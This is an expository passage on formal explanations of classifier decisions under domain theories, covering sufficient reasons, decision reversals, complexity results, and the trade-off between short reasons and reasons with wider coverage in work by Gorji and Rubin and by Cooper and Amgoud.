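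Carbonnel and colleagues also tested whether these trees are useful in practice. On a dataset about buying cars, a tree of depth two with two tests, each joining two conditions with "or", was about 1% more accurate on average than an ordinary tree of depth three with five tests. Across their experiments, they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between two-feature trees of depth five and ordinary trees of depth seven. They chose these depths so that explanations would have about the same average length.

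### Sufficient reasons become shorter

A domain theory can also shorten sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a decision. In the income example, suppose an applicant earns more than 30 and has not repaid a loan. If all eight inputs were possible, the only sufficient reason for the approval would be a ∧ b. With the theory a ⇒ b, the reason shrinks to a, because everyone who earns more than 30 also earns more than 20.

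A program can find this reason by starting with all three feature values and trying to drop each in turn:

1. Without a, the values b = 1 and r = 0 also fit an applicant with a = 0, whom the bank refuses. The program keeps a.
2. Without b, the only refusing leaf compatible with a = 1 and r = 0 requires b = 0, which the theory rules out. The program drops b.
3. Without r, the same leaf is the only obstacle, so the program drops r and returns a.

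Each attempt requires one path-by-path check on the leaves of the other class, so finding one reason takes time at most proportional to n × L × (n + |Σ|). In the earlier example with 50 features, this is about 500 million steps.

The theory also affects which changes would reverse a decision. Suppose another bank lends to anyone who earns at least 40, and to people who earn at least 30 if they have repaid a loan. It refuses an applicant who earns 20 and has repaid a loan. Without the theory, changing only "at least 40" to 1 seems to be enough, but no one can earn both at least 40 and less than 30. The correct change is to earn at least 30.

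The table combines the results of Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues with what follows when the theory is in DNNF. "Yes" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists for a decision tree. "No" means either that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP or that the output can be exponentially long.

| Task | No theory, or two-literal clauses | Horn clauses | DNNF | Any CNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one sufficient reason | yes | yes | yes | no |
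| Find a shortest sufficient reason | no | no | no | no |
| Find one reversing change with no unnecessary parts | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Find a reversing change to the fewest features | yes | no | yes | no |
| List all reversing changes with no unnecessary parts | yes | no | no | no |

When the theory is a DNNF, the program finds the smallest change by giving each literal a weight of 1 if it differs from the applicant's value and 0 otherwise. For each leaf of the other class, it sets the literals on the path to that leaf to true in the theory, then adds weights at AND gates and takes the minimum at OR gates. It then adds the number of changes on the path itself.

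Listing all the changes that would reverse a decision can take exponential time because there may be exponentially many of them. Suppose a form has twenty questions with three possible answers each, and the decision changes only if all twenty answers change. Each answer has two alternatives, so there are 2^20, or over a million, ways to reverse the decision.

### Should a reason be short or cover more people?

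In *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2022) treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs, so a sufficient reason for an approval only has to guarantee approval for the possible ones. They prove that these reasons are exactly the ordinary sufficient reasons of the formula Σ ⇒ f, where Σ is the constraint and f is the classifier. This formula is true on every impossible input. For a refusal, the formula is Σ ⇒ ¬f. Using Σ ∧ f for approvals would count impossible inputs as refusals, and the reasons would have to include features just to exclude those inputs.

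Under their definition, adding constraints never makes the shortest reason longer. They tested this on a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries, with constraints saying that each patient belongs to exactly one category for age, eye response and so on. Of the 109,120 inputs they considered, 5,440 had no reason with one or two literals. Among these, using the constraints raised the share whose shortest reason had three literals from 27% to 56%, and lowered the share that needed five from 44% to 7%.

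A theory can also produce odd reasons. *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* (Cooper and Marques-Silva, 2021) describes a medicine that doctors may prescribe to anyone who has flu and is not pregnant. Bob has flu and gets the medicine. One sufficient reason is that he has flu and is not pregnant. Another is that he has flu and is a man, although the rule doesn't mention gender.

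In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2023) use dependencies between features to exclude reasons like the one about gender. They define the coverage of a reason as the set of possible inputs it applies to, and reject a reason if another valid reason for the same decision covers all of those inputs and more. The reason about pregnancy covers every man with flu, as well as women with flu who aren't pregnant, so only that reason remains.

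Cooper and Amgoud's definition can remove many reasons. Suppose a classifier uses only one of 21 features, and under the theory that feature equals 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty equal 1. If all of an input's features equal 1, any ten of those twenty are a sufficient reason for its class. The definition replaces these 184,756 reasons with the single feature that the classifier uses.

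However, the reason with the widest coverage may be longer. For one head-injury patient, the path in the tree had five literals. Without the theory, the sufficient reason had four: the patient was in neither of the two oldest age groups, and had certain motor and pupil results. With the theory, Gorji and Rubin also found a reason with three literals, which replaced the two age conditions with "in the youngest age group". The four-literal reason covers more patients, so the coverage rule would eliminate the shorter one. In an earlier version of their paper, *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021), Gorji and Rubin decided against requiring maximal coverage because it can eliminate shorter reasons. A patient may prefer the short reason, while an auditor who wants to understand the general policy may learn more from the wide one.

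Finding reasons with wide coverage also takes more computing time. Under Gorji and Rubin's definition, finding a reason is about as hard as finding one without constraints, provided that a program can build Σ ⇒ f in polynomial time. For an arbitrary classifier, finding a reason takes a polynomial number of SAT checks. Cooper and Amgoud prove that testing whether a valid reason has maximal coverage is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is probably harder than SAT. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues left open how much easier this test becomes for decision trees with suitable theories.

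Cooper and Amgoud therefore also propose checking reasons only on a sample of m inputs. With n features, finding an ordinary reason then takes time proportional to mn², and finding one with maximal coverage takes time proportional to m²n². For 1,000 inputs and 50 features, that is 2.5 million and 2.5 billion steps, respectively. The method works for any classifier that a program can run, even if its formula is unknown.

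The sample effectively becomes a domain theory under which every other input is impossible. The reasons may therefore lose *coherence*, the property that reasons for different classes never apply to the same possible input. Suppose a classifier labels a mouse a mammal and an eagle not a mammal. In a sample without a platypus, "produces milk" may be a sufficient reason for the first decision and "lays eggs" for the second. A platypus does both, so the two reasons would put it in opposite classes. Reasons that hold for all possible inputs can't conflict like this, because the classifier gives each input only one class. For a decision tree with a suitable theory, the path-by-path check finds such reasons in polynomial time without sampling.
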